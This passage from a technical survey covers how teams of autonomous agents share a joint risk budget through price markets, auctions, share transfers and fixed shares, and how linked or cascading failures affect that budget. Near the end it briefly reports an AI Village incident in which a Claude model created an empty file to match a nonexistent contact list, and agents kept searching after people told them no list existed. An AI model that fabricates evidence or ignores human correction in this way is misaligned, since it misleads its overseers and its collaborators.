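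Brent's method finds a single number. A team with separate budgets for different events, such as crashes and late arrivals, needs a price for each, which makes the search harder.

### How well it worked

In the fuller simulation of the firefighting pair, where the tanker received 99.2% of the risk, MIRA reached a total cost of 53.77. That is within 0.01% of the central planner's result, as the theory says it should be. The more informative test was of speed. Ono and Williams averaged ten runs with random constraints for each size of team:

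| Agents | Central planner | Price with proportional steps | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

When the price was updated in proportional steps, the market was slower than the central planner it was meant to replace, so how the price is updated matters a great deal.

MIRA's advantage at these sizes comes mostly from using more processors. Its agents calculated in parallel, and eight processors running for 37.5 seconds use 300 processor-seconds, about the same as the central planner's 318.5. The totals are also roughly even for two and four agents. The case for MIRA is stronger in larger teams, because Ono shows that the central planner's worst-case work grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of agents, while MIRA's total work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Brent's method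 needed about 40 rounds however many agents there were, because it always searches for one number. *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon optimal control* (Williams and Ono, 2010) reports that the coordinator's part took under 0.1% of the computation time.

With one processor per agent, the time grew about linearly with the size of the team, although in theory it should not grow. This is because each round lasts as long as its slowest agent, and a larger team is more likely to include a slow one. The times also exclude communication. A delay of half a second per round would add about 20 seconds, more than half of MIRA's time for eight agents.

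### What the method assumes

MIRA relies on each agent to calculate its own probability of failure from a known distribution of disturbances, and the coordinator sees only the result. If the tanker's height errors are 20% larger than its model assumes, it is allocated a risk of 0.0993% but runs a risk of about 0.5%, five times its share. The agents' demands still add up to the budget.

The agents must also take the price as given. This is an odd assumption when one buyer, the tanker, accounts for 99% of demand and could hold the price down by asking for less than it wants. The assumption is harmless if one operator has programmed all the agents to respond honestly, but agents with different owners might have reason to misstate their demands.

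The market also assumes that only the budget links the agents. The team's cost is the sum of the agents' separate costs, and no other constraint involves more than one agent. If the observer's pictures helped the tanker aim, flying lower would be worth more to the team than to the observer, and the observer would buy too little risk. Collisions are even harder to handle, because their probability depends on both flight paths and neither aircraft can calculate it alone. Ono leaves collision avoidance out of the market and handles it with a separate procedure. Another option is to divide the effort of staying apart among the agents. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (2026) notes that existing methods often split this effort equally or fix each agent's share in advance, and draws on auction theory to divide it according to the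 agents' private preferences.

The last assumption is convexity, and it fails as soon as agents choose between a few distinct options. Suppose two drones share a budget of 0.1%, and each can take a safe route or a short cut:

- Drone A's short cut saves 10 minutes and carries a risk of 0.06%, so A will pay up to 1.67 minutes per 0.01% of risk.
- Drone B's short cut saves 12 minutes and carries a risk of 0.1%, so B will pay up to 1.2 minutes per 0.01%.

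At a price above 1.67, neither drone buys risk. Between 1.2 and 1.67 only A does, and below 1.2 both do, which brings the total risk to 0.16%. No price makes demand equal to the budget. The best plan is to send only B through its short cut, but B never buys at a price where A doesn't. A coordinator that searched through prices would end up with A's short cut, which saves two minutes less than B's.

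### Prices when routes are discrete

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2026) adapts the price to this kind of problem. The agents navigate by sight on a map of waypoints they have built from experience, and neural networks estimate the length and risk of each link. The planner first finds a path for each agent alone, then looks for collisions and replans around them. When it cannot find a path within an agent's share of the risk budget, it divides the budget again in one of two ways.

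The simpler one gives the stuck agent only as much risk as it needs, and takes it from agents that could manage with less. This is quick, but it takes the risk from donors in a fixed order, regardless of whose path gets longer as a result.

The other is a market, in which the planner first finds the safest and the shortest path for every agent. If even the safest paths together exceed the budget, it drops that branch of the search. If all the shortest paths fit, each agent gets the risk its shortest path needs. Otherwise the planner searches for a price by repeatedly halving the price range. At each price, every agent tries several shares close to its current one and picks the path with the lowest sum of length and risk multiplied by the price. Whenever the chosen set of paths fits the budget, the planner keeps it if it is shorter than the best set so far. The planner can therefore return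 a usable answer even if no price balances demand and supply, but it can miss the best combination, as a price search does with drones A and B.

In tests, this planner succeeded more often than the other methods tested, and agents took shorter paths as the budget grew. Parimi and Williams also ran it on small physical drones. The budget in these experiments limits the sum of the networks' risk estimates, so it bounds the real probability of failure only if those estimates are accurate.

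### Auctioning the options

If agents have a limited number of options, a coordinator can collect them and choose the best combination. *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources* (Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues, 2023) does this for teams that share a resource, such as a day's charge from one solar panel. The team has $L$ units to share, and the probability that it uses more must stay below $\Delta$. Failure here means running short, which an agent cannot rule out because it doesn't know exactly how much of the resource its task will use.

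Each agent submits a list of bids, each stating a number of units $k$, the value $b$ that the agent expects to get from them, and the probability $\varepsilon$ that it will overrun $k$. A robot might offer to do a job worth 50 with 10 units and a 1% chance of overrunning, or a job worth 60 with the same 10 units and a 4% chance. Each bid is based on a plan that the agent will follow if the bid wins, but the auctioneer never sees the plan. To prepare its bids, an agent works through its possible plans and keeps those that no other plan beats on both value and overrun risk.

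The auctioneer then picks at most one bid from each agent to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i b_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \le L, \qquad \prod_i (1-\varepsilon_i) \ge 1-\Delta .$$

If overruns are independent, the product is the probability that no agent overruns. Taking logarithms turns the limit on this product into a limit on a sum, $\sum_i -\ln(1-\varepsilon_i) \le -\ln(1-\Delta)$, so each bid uses a fixed amount of the risk budget and a standard integer-programming solver can find the winners. In the drone example, this kind of selection would correctly choose B's short cut.

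The team can exceed $L$ only if some agent exceeds its $k_i$. But the calculation of how likely that is assumes that agents overrun independently, and a cloudy day or a shared fault could make many robots overrun together in ways the product doesn't capture. The auctioneer could drop this assumption by using the union bound, $\sum_i \varepsilon_i \le \Delta$, instead. With $\Delta$ at 5%, this would lower the total overrun probability it can hand out only slightly, from at most 5.13% to 5%. Gautier and colleagues describe their method as avoiding conservative approximation, which is a little generous, because the auction counts it as a failure when one robot uses a unit too many, even if another leaves one unused and the team stays within its limit.

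They tested the auction in a simulated maze on Mars, with $\Delta$ at 5%. Robots could move for free and reach the intended square 40% of the time, or spend one unit of the resource and reach it 95% of the time. The comparison methods each had a serious weakness:

- A planner that considered all the robots together gave the best possible answer, but ran past the 500-second limit with more than two robots.
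- A planner that limited only the average use earned the most reward but broke the limit in 25% to 50% of runs.
- A third method lowered the limit so far that keeping average use below it would guarantee the 5%. In small teams this left the robots with at most a tenth of the resource to plan with.

The auction used about as much of the resource as the joint planner and planned much faster. It earned more than the third method in small teams and at least as much in large ones.

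A second test had 1,000 simulated customers and a shared advertising budget. When the budget was large, the auction did worse than a version of the lowered limit fine-tuned through simulation, which gave the best results but took much longer to compute. In a large team of independent agents, the total stays close to its average because its random variation grows only with the square root of the number of agents. Planning for the average with a modest safety margin then works well. The auction was also at a disadvantage because its agents bid only in multiples of ten units to save time.

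*Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources* (Gautier, Rigter and colleagues, 2023) limits the team's average resource use in the worst 5% of cases, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. An agent's risk contribution is its own average use in those same cases, so the contributions add up exactly to the team's figure. In the paper's illustration, contributions of 2.9 and 5.9 add up to 8.8.

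In this method, a planner rather than an auction decides which agents must reduce their risk. The agents start with plans that ignore risk. The planner finds the agent that contributes the most risk per unit of reward, makes it replan with a slightly lower contribution, and repeats this until the team meets its limit. In the maze, this came close to the best possible reward wherever the researchers could calculate it, and it handled teams far too large for a joint planner. The rule for choosing the agent is questionable, though, because it compares each agent's total risk with its total reward, whereas the best division depends on how much reward each agent would lose by taking slightly less risk. An agent with a large reward may be taking some risk that gains it almost nothing, and the rule would not select it.

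### Markets with human traders

The traders in MIRA are programs that follow instructions. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) proposed a market for people to control access to sensitive documents. The organisation issues a limited number of risk tokens. Software estimates the expected damage from each request and charges for it in tokens, and employees who run short can buy more from colleagues with an internal currency. In simulations, the market gave more benefit than central allocation in advance for the same total risk.

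Molloy and colleagues list several objections to their own proposal, including that employees might hoard tokens or collude. To the objection that risk estimates may be inaccurate, they reply that the cap on tokens still holds. But if the software underestimates the damage from some kind of document, the expected damage can exceed the limit even when token use stays within the cap.

*Risk Trading in a Chance-Constrained Stochastic Electricity Market* (2020) describes a different kind of risk trading. Electricity producers with uncertain profits trade securities at prices that depend on the outcome, so one firm can pay another to bear a loss. A joint risk budget has no equivalent of this insurance, because if an aircraft crashes, the whole team has failed no matter who paid for the risk.

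### When a price is worth the trouble

Finding a price takes about forty rounds of planning, while fixed shares take one. The extra planning probably isn't worthwhile for a team of similar agents, because the best split is only slightly better than equal shares. Equal shares also suit a team that has to replan every few seconds.

A price is most useful when equal shares leave some agent unable to do its job. In a market, the drone that has to pass through a risky gap reports that it needs at least 0.07%, and the price rises until the other drones reduce their demand enough to leave it that much. A price also helps when agents differ widely and the coordinator can't tell by how much, perhaps because each agent's planning software comes from a different supplier. If the coordinator has good models of the agents and the team is small, it can plan centrally without a market.

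An operator can avoid most of the work by running the market occasionally and keeping the resulting shares in between. Performance changes little near the best split, so somewhat outdated shares still work nearly as well, and they still add up to $\Delta$. If the operator instead keeps the price and lets agents buy as much risk as they like, the price acts as a fixed penalty and no longer limits the team's total risk. Suppose a second tanker, identical to the first, joins the firefighting pair while the price stays at 29,900. It also buys 0.0993%, and the team's total risk becomes almost twice the budget. The price would have to rise to about 56,500 to bring the total back to 0.1%.

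## What must agents tell one another?

A coordinator that runs a market for risk may exchange a price and a demand with every agent forty times before any agent moves. Other arrangements need far fewer messages, or none once the task has begun. The table shows the number of messages for $N$ agents and $K$ rounds of negotiation, where each message has one sender and one receiver.

| Arrangement | Who sends what | Messages | With 8 agents and 40 rounds |
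|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Each agent sends a full model of itself and receives a plan | $2N$, all large | 16 |
| Price on risk | The coordinator sends a price, and each agent replies with its demand | $2NK$, one number each | 640 |
| Agreement between neighbours | Each agent sends its marginal gain to its neighbours | $2NK$ in a ring, $N(N-1)K$ if everyone talks to everyone | 640 or 2,240 |
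| Central training, separate execution | Nothing during the task | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed shares | The coordinator sends each agent its share before the task | $N$ | 8 |

The central planner's 16 messages carry much more information than the market's 640. *Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (Lyons, Calliess and Hanebeck, 2018) gives the planner a model of how each agent moves and many samples of where it might end up. The planner can then limit the probability that any two agents collide, which it could not calculate from prices and demands. The paper sets a separate limit for each agent and each pair. With ten agents, a planner with a joint budget would have to fit 55 of these limits under $\Delta$.

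Short messages can still reveal a lot. After forty rounds, the coordinator has forty points on an agent's demand curve, which give a good estimate of how much that agent values risk. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Distributed Constraint-coupled Resource Allocation* about agents that send each other their marginal gains. This disclosure hardly matters when one operator runs all the agents, but it might when the agents belong to competing firms.

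### Stopping before the price has settled

In a market, the agents' demands add up to $\Delta$ only once the price is right. If the team has to move before then, it may take more risk than $\Delta$ allows.

Suppose three drones share a risk budget of 0.1%, or 10 units of 0.01% each, and can save time by taking more risk. When a drone's share is $\delta$ units, extra risk saves time at a rate of $12-\delta$ minutes per unit for drone A, $9-\delta$ for drone B and $7-\delta$ for drone C. The coordinator announces a threshold of $p$ minutes per unit, and each drone asks for the share at which its rate falls to $p$. The drones therefore ask for $12-p$, $9-p$ and $7-p$ units. The coordinator starts with $p=0$ and each round raises $p$ by $1/6$ for every unit requested beyond the 10 available.

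| Price | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.09% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.19% |
| 4.5 | 0.075% | 0.045% | 0.025% | 0.145% |
| 5.25 | 0.0675% | 0.0375% | 0.0175% | 0.1225% |
| 6 (the right price) | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

Each round halves the excess without eliminating it. Drones that set off after the second price would have nearly twice the risk the operator allowed. Boyd, of Stanford University, warns in lecture slides that the intermediate answers of price-based methods are "generally infeasible". He fixes this by moving them to a nearby point that satisfies the constraint and then having each part of the system plan again from there.

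When demands exceed a risk budget, the simplest repair is to scale them all down by the same factor. At a price of 3, this gives the drones 0.047%, 0.032% and 0.021%. They save 81.6 minutes in total, which is 1.4 minutes less than at the right price but 4.9 more than with equal shares. The firefighting pair loses almost nothing from scaling, because its two demands stay in nearly the same proportion when the price changes. At a price of 10,000, the two aircraft's demands total 0.334%, and scaling them down gives the tanker 99.3% of the budget, the same as at the right price.

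Scaling down every request works badly when an agent needs a minimum amount of risk. If drone A needs at least 0.05% to make its trip, a scaled share of 0.047% keeps it on the ground, even though the budget has room for the trip. The coordinator should instead grant every minimum first and scale only what the drones request beyond that. A then gets 0.064%, B 0.021% and C 0.014%, which saves 82.4 minutes. To do this, the coordinator also needs each drone's minimum, which Ono and Williams already collect in MIRA.

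Another weakness of scaling down is that each drone must receive its reduced share and plan again, because its existing plan uses more risk than that share allows. A drone that misses the message will fly the old plan.

A coordinator that may have to stop early can avoid this by approaching the right price from above. At a price of 7, the drones ask for 0.05%, 0.02% and nothing, which fits within the budget. Stopping there would leave 0.03% of risk unused and save only 63.5 minutes, but scaling the demands up to use the whole budget raises the saving to 81.8 minutes. A drone that misses the message to scale up flies more cautiously than it needs to. MIRA's search always keeps one price that is too high, so its coordinator has a safe set of demands to fall back on.

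### Passing shares instead of prices

Methods that search for a price are called price-directed. In a share-directed method, agents start with shares that add up to $\Delta$ and then move risk from one to another. Doostmohammadian and Pequito (2025), in *Distributed Allocation and Resource Scheduling Algorithms Resilient to Link Failure*, give a version that needs no coordinator. Let $g_i$ be agent $i$'s marginal gain from risk. In each round, the agents tell their neighbours their marginal gains, and each agent updates its share:

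$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \eta \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j) .$$

The sum runs over agent $i$'s neighbours, and $\eta$ is the step size. Because the weights are symmetric ($w_{ij} = w_{ji}$), each transfer gives one agent exactly what it takes from the other, so the total never changes. The transfers stop when all the marginal gains are equal, which is the condition for the best division.

Suppose drone B can talk to both of the others, but A and C cannot reach each other. With equal starting shares, weights of 1 and a step of one third, the drones get these results:

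| Round | A | B | C | Total | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0333% | 0.0333% | 0.0333% | 0.1% | 76.7 |
| 1 | 0.0433% | 0.0300% | 0.0267% | 0.1% | 80.2 |
| 2 | 0.0489% | 0.0300% | 0.0211% | 0.1% | 81.8 |
| 3 | 0.0526% | 0.0300% | 0.0174% | 0.1% | 82.5 |

The drones can stop after any round and use the shares they have, a property control engineers call anytime feasibility. This requires starting shares that add up to the budget, and equal shares will do. *Survey of Distributed Algorithms for Resource Allocation over Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also covers methods that can start from any shares, but these reach the right total only over time. If the team stops early, the shares may not add up to the budget, as with a price.

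The team can exceed its risk budget even when the shares add up to the correct total. Doostmohammadian and Pequito use a penalty to enforce limits on individual shares, so an agent can slightly overstep its limit. If C's share slipped to −0.01%, A and B could hold 0.11% between them. C cannot run a negative risk, so the team could exceed its 0.1% budget. An agent must therefore never give away more than it has. The proof that the method converges assumes a limit on how fast marginal gains can change, but with Gaussian margins there is no such limit as a share approaches zero. Giving every agent a small minimum share would solve this.

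Transfers also preserve a wrong total. If an agent restarts and forgets that it gave some risk away, or the operator lowers $\Delta$ during the task, the shares will add up to more than the budget, and further transfers won't correct this. In a method designed by Wu and colleagues, agents keep a small buffer of unused resource and return to the limit within a set number of rounds after a disturbance. A fixed buffer reduces performance somewhat, while one that shrinks over time lets the agents eventually reach the best division. For a risk budget, this method can correct the planned shares but can't undo risk that the agents ran while the total was too high.

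### Fleets of thousands

With 2,000 agents, a market's coordinator would handle 4,000 messages in every round. If agents talk only to neighbours, each agent's load depends on how many neighbours it has, not on the size of the fleet. *Resilient and Efficient Allocation for Large-Scale Autonomous Fleets via Decentralized Coordination* (Perukari and Khoroshevskaya, 2025) tested this with 200 to 2,000 simulated electric vehicles sharing charging stations. Each vehicle forecasts how much energy it will need, adds a safety margin, and proposes how much to draw from each station. It then exchanges proposals with its neighbours and revises its own, and a penalty applies if it departs from the value the proposals are converging on. This is a form of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split a large optimisation problem.

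The vehicles reached agreement in 10 to 20 rounds at every fleet size. With about four neighbours each, they needed 2.5 times as many rounds as with twelve, so the total number of messages was similar. The sparse network left 1.2% of vehicles short of energy, compared with 0.8% in the dense one and 1.6% with no communication. That is 50% more failures in the sparse network than in the dense one, although Perukari and Khoroshevskaya treat the gap as minor because it is under one percentage point.

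The paper's numbers need some caution because its text and tables disagree. For 2,000 vehicles, the text gives a total of 12 seconds to reach agreement, while a table gives 3.4 seconds per round, which would come to at least 34 seconds. The text and the table both show the method running roughly ten times as fast as a central solver. The failure rates in the text are also several times those in the tables.

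More importantly, these vehicles negotiate over charging capacity, not risk. Each has the same fixed limit on its own probability of running short, and nothing limits the fleet's total risk. At the 0.7% failure rate in the main results table, about 14 vehicles in a fleet of 2,000 would run short, so a joint limit on the probability of any vehicle running short could not realistically be met. The experiment is still useful evidence that thousands of agents can agree on how to divide a shared resource. If they stop negotiating early, however, they stay only approximately within the stations' capacities, and they would stay only approximately within a risk budget too.

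### Late and lost messages

A round of negotiation normally lasts until the slowest agent has replied, but a coordinator in a market can sometimes continue without that reply. In a convex problem, an agent never demands more risk when the price rises, so its last demand at a lower price is a safe upper limit on its current demand. If the price has fallen since that demand, the coordinator has to wait.

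Agents that pass shares have a similar choice. *Distributed Delay-Tolerant Strategies for Equality-Constraint Sum-Preserving Resource Allocation* (2023) recommends waiting for at least one message on every link when delays are long, and using whatever has arrived when they are short. Agents need smaller steps when their information is old, because they may keep correcting a difference that no longer exists. In simulations by Doostmohammadian and Pequito, a large step worked with delays of up to two rounds but failed with delays of up to four or six. A step a quarter of the size worked in all three cases, but more slowly.

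They also tested lost messages, using 50 agents with about ten links each. The agents still approached the best division when 92% of links failed at random in each round. At that rate, nearly half the agents would have no working link in a typical round. A failed link only postpones a transfer, and over several rounds the working links connect the whole team. *Distributed Constraint-Coupled Optimization over Lossy Networks* (Doostmohammadian, Khan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the agents don't have to adjust the weights on their other links when one fails, although many averaging methods require this.

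These results assume that a link fails in both directions at once. If A hears from B but B does not hear from A, A may raise its share by 0.01% while B keeps its own, and the total rises to 0.11%. To prevent this, the agent giving up part of its share should cut it first and then send that amount to the other. If the message is lost, part of the budget goes unused, but the team does not exceed it.

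Old prices are dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the price for the three drones settles at 6, but the last price A received was 4.5. A will use 0.075% and the team's total will be 0.115%. So the coordinator should finish by sending each agent its share as a fixed number. When it changes the shares later, it should send the cuts first, wait for confirmation, and then send the increases.

### Agents that join or leave

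A new agent must start with no share of the risk budget and wait for others to give some up. If ten agents hold 0.01% each of a 0.1% budget and an eleventh arrives with an equal share of 0.0091%, the total is 0.109%, which is over budget until the others cut their shares. An operator who expects new agents could keep part of the budget in reserve.

A coordinator should not reassign an agent's share just because the agent has gone silent, since a drone with a broken radio may still be flying. One solution is to put an expiry time on every share. An agent that cannot renew its share must land or stop before it expires, and the coordinator can then reassign the share without hearing from the agent. This works only if the agent can stop safely and its share covers the risk of stopping.

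### When agents have to send their plans

Single numbers are enough when only the budget links the agents. Vehicles that might collide also need to know where the others intend to go. Huang, Ayton and Williams (2019), in *RADMPC*, describe a planner that reduces how many vehicles it has to consider together. It works in three stages:

1. The vehicles plan one at a time, in random order. Each treats the latest plans of the others as moving obstacles, and may use an equal part of the remaining risk budget. After it plans a step, the planner deducts the risk of that step from a common pool. Vehicles that have reached their goals no longer count when the planner divides the pool.
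2. The planner looks for pairs of vehicles with more than a one-in-a-million chance of colliding on these rough routes, and puts them in the same group.
3. It plans each group again with Iterative Risk Allocation. A group of $m$ vehicles gets a budget of $\Delta m/N$.

A central planner for eight vehicles has to consider all 28 pairs that might collide. Huang and colleagues tested their method on 50 random problems for each fleet size from two to eight, with a risk budget of 5%. In most of these problems, the vehicles split into groups of only one or two. With eight vehicles, the method was on average 46 times as fast as planning for everyone together, counting only computing time. If the vehicles sent each plan separately to every other vehicle, the first stage would take up to 560 messages over ten time steps, and each message would contain a whole route.

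The method usually kept the probability of collision within the budget, but it did so less reliably as fleets grew. Huang and colleagues suggest that in larger fleets the rough routes can differ from those of a central planner, so the method groups the wrong vehicles. The way it divides the budget may add to the problem, because the groups' budgets add up to $\Delta$ and leave nothing for collisions between vehicles in different groups. That risk is tiny on the rough routes, but the third stage can change the routes, and the planner does not recheck them against each other.

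### When shares have to be fixed in advance

Some teams cannot rely on communication. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as rescuers in hostile areas and electrical grids where a local power cut also brings down the communication network. The survey sorts methods for sharing a limited resource by whether the agents can always communicate and by how strict the limit is.

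| | The limit must hold every time | The limit must hold on average |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can always communicate | Fix shares for the worst case, or adjust them during the task | Any method |
| Agents may lose contact | Fix shares for the worst case | Fix shares for the worst case or for average use |

Planning for average use is much easier, and de Nijs and colleagues note that it can even allow efficient methods that find the best answer. Agents can plan this way under a joint risk budget because a probability of failure is already an average over everything that might happen. An agent with a share of 0.03% may run a risk of 0.3% in one situation out of ten if it runs none in the other nine. The union bound still holds, and the agent doesn't need to tell anyone which situation it is in. Planning for average use isn't enough for a limit on electrical power, because a cable can overload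 on a single day even if average use is low.

The drawback of fixing shares in advance is that they must be set when the least information is available. An agent may finish early or find its route blocked, and without communication no other agent can use its share. *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (de Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) tested a compromise for agents that can communicate but should do so rarely. The agents follow an initial plan that respects the limit only on average. They replan together when their next actions would break the limit, or when their expected future use has drifted too far from the plan.

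In simulations of home heating and planetary rovers, agents regularly broke the limit if they never replanned, but never broke it if they replanned when necessary. In small heating problems, replanning when necessary came very close to the best possible result and took far less computing time. Replanning at every step was worse for heating because it made the agents too cautious. The rovers gained from replanning more often, probably because it let them move resources from broken rovers to working ones. In a team with a joint risk budget, a broken agent usually means the team has already failed, so the gain would come from agents that finish early. Such a team should start with fixed shares that add up to $\Delta$, so that agents that lose contact can carry on safely with their shares.

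## What changes when the agents' failures are linked?

The union bound does not assume independence, so it still holds when one fault can bring down several agents at once. The guarantee has two conditions, though, and tests of agents on their own cannot confirm either:

- Each share $\delta_i$ must cover the agent's probability of failing while it works in the team. A drone that crashes on 0.1% of solo flights may crash on 0.3% of flights in formation, where it passes through the wake of the others.
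- The sum must include failures that arise between agents, such as collisions.

A shared cause of failure breaks neither condition. It matters because many teams rely on agents to cover for one another.

### One cause, many failures

If every drone in a team uses the same outdated map, they may all fly into the same new mast. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They usually model it by splitting each component's failures into independent ones and ones caused by events that fail the whole group. The beta factor is the fraction caused by group-wide events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes that this model is still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508.

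If ten agents each fail with probability 0.1%, and a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause they all share, then that cause occurs with probability 0.01% and each agent has a separate risk of about 0.09%.

| Event | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten fails | 0.996% | 0.906% |
| At least two fail | 0.0045% | 0.0136% |
| All ten fail | $10^{-30}$ | 0.01% |

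The overlap slightly lowers the chance that at least one agent fails, but it raises the chance that all ten fail from almost zero to 1 in 10,000 runs. A joint risk budget that counts any failure is therefore still safe, but an argument that the team is safe because it has backups may be badly wrong.

Suppose three of these agents decide by majority vote, so the team fails only when at least two are wrong. The team would fail about 3 times in a million decisions if the agents were independent, but the shared cause raises this to about 102. Adding more voters would barely help, because nearly all of these failures come from the shared cause. Linked failures matter much less for agents that fail often, since even independent ones would regularly fail together. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three agents each succeed 61% of the time. A majority vote would fail in 33.8% of cases if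 they were independent and in about 37% with the correlation the researchers measured.

A planner can also waste less of the budget by listing a known shared cause as a separate item and counting it once. In the example, 0.01% for the shared cause plus ten shares of 0.09% is 0.91%. If nine tenths of each agent's failures were shared, the total would be 0.19%, and the agents could take about five times as much risk within a 1% budget. Counting the cause once is reasonable when it is a known part that engineers can test, such as a common navigation signal. If the planner overestimates how much of the risk is shared, the team will exceed its budget.

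### Failures between agents

An interaction failure arises between agents and does not appear when each is tested alone. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 0.05% chance of a collision, the pairs alone can use up to 2.25%, more than twice a budget of 1%, before any agent has failed by itself. The budget must therefore cover both kinds of failure:

$$\sum_i \delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij} \le \Delta ,$$

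where $\delta_{ij}$ is the part reserved for a joint failure of agents $i$ and $j$. If the operator reserves half of the 1% for pairs, each agent gets 0.05% and each pair 0.011%. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and each gets only 0.0001%. For Gaussian errors, that raises the margin for a pair from 3.69 to 4.75 standard deviations, which may be affordable in open sky but not in a crowded warehouse.

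The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of pairs that can collide. If the ten agents work in a row of separate areas, so that only neighbours can collide, there are nine such pairs. At 0.05% each, they need at most 0.45% in total, which fits within the reserve.

The reserve can also favour pairs that are likely to need it. Theurkauf, Kottinger and colleagues (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties*, limit each robot's chance of a collision at each time step. They divide this allowance between obstacles and other robots according to the total volume of each, and then give more of the robots' part to those nearby. (The published formula divides by the sum of the distances instead of the sum of their reciprocals, so the shares don't add up to the allowance. A robot with two neighbours, each half a unit away, would give each of them twice the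 whole amount.)

Tests by Theurkauf and colleagues suggest that how the risk budget is divided matters less than how accurately risk is estimated. With six robots in a small space, a planner with equal shares and a crude estimate of collision risk never found a plan within three minutes. Giving nearby robots larger shares raised the success rate to 12% for robots with simple motion, but did not help robots that steer like a unicycle. With equal shares and a more accurate estimate, the planner succeeded every time. In larger teams, the shares became too small to plan with. The team could plan for 30 robots only by checking each pair's collision risk against the full limit, which does not limit a robot's total risk from all its neighbours.

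Their limit applies to each robot, so a collision counts against both robots involved. Adding these limits to get a total for the team therefore counts every collision twice. This is safe but wasteful, and assigning each pair's risk to only one of the two robots avoids the double counting.

Interaction failures between language-model agents are harder to list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent. The chatbot summarises the request accurately but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Each agent might have passed its own tests. If the chatbot had sent the request on a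 form with required fields, the booking agent could have seen which fields were empty and asked for the missing details.

Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems was miscoordination of this kind. If that proportion held for a team whose agents' separately tested risks add up to 1%, the team would fail about 1.5% of the time. The proportion surely varies with the task and the models. Nobody can list every way two such agents might misunderstand each other, so it seems more practical to keep one common reserve for interaction failures and estimate its size by testing the whole team together.

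### When one failure causes another

In a cascade, one agent's failure makes another's more likely. Suppose agent A fails 0.1% of the time and passes its results to agent B. B also fails 0.1% of the time when A succeeds, but half the time when A fails. B's overall probability of failure is then about 0.15%, and the two agents' probabilities add up to 0.25%. The chance that at least one agent fails is only about 0.2%, because the sum double-counts the 0.05% of runs in which both fail.

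In a long chain, this double counting greatly overstates the risk. Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each starts a failure in about 0.1% of runs, and any failure also brings down every later agent. The last agent then fails in about 1% of runs. The ten agents' failure probabilities add up to about 5.5%, although the chance that any agent fails is still about 1%.

A planner can count each cascade once by charging only the first failure. Number the agents in the order in which they act, and let $q_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ fails given that no earlier agent has. Then

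$$\Pr[\text{any failure}] = \sum_i \Pr[F_i \text{ and no earlier failure}] \le \sum_i q_i .$$

Every run that goes wrong has exactly one first failure, so counting first failures counts each of these runs once. An agent's share of the risk budget therefore needs to cover only the runs in which that agent fails first. If agents act repeatedly, the planner can order the failures by time step instead.

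The $q_i$ still have to be measured with the agents working together. Agent A may produce results that are slightly off but not bad enough to count as a failure, and these may make B fail. Such a run counts toward B's share, and a test that gave B perfect inputs would miss it.

Counting first failures also doesn't measure how far the damage spreads. The chain of ten has the same 1% chance of at least one failure as ten unconnected agents, but on average it has 5.5 times as many failed agents. If harm grows with the number of failures, the operator needs a separate limit on harm.

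How far errors spread depends heavily on how the team is organised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers put faults into the messages between language-model agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, because correct information could reach its destination by another path, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. Of the failures, 21% gave no immediate signal, so a later agent would have had no obvious reason to stop.

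Handing work on can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that in three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, although each step slightly reduced the quality of the answers in other ways. The two results are compatible because one experiment deliberately corrupted messages and the other let agents revise ordinary drafts. A planner therefore cannot assume that handoffs will add errors or remove them without testing the team.

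Reid and colleagues describe a real cascade from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-contact list that did not exist. When asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then took the file as evidence that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The error spread even though the agents ran on different models.

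### When only the team's total counts

In some missions, unlike those discussed so far, one agent's success can make up for another's failure. If four drones have to survey an area together and one covers less than expected, another may cover more. The team fails only if the total is too low.

Ponda, Johnson and How (2012), in *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, work out the shares for this case. Suppose agent $i$'s result is Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. With a share of $\delta$, it promises an amount that it will miss with probability $\delta$, which is $\mu_i - \sigma_i z(\delta)$, where $z$ is the Gaussian safety margin. The team promises the sum of these amounts:

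$$\sum_i \mu_i - z(\delta)\sum_i \sigma_i .$$

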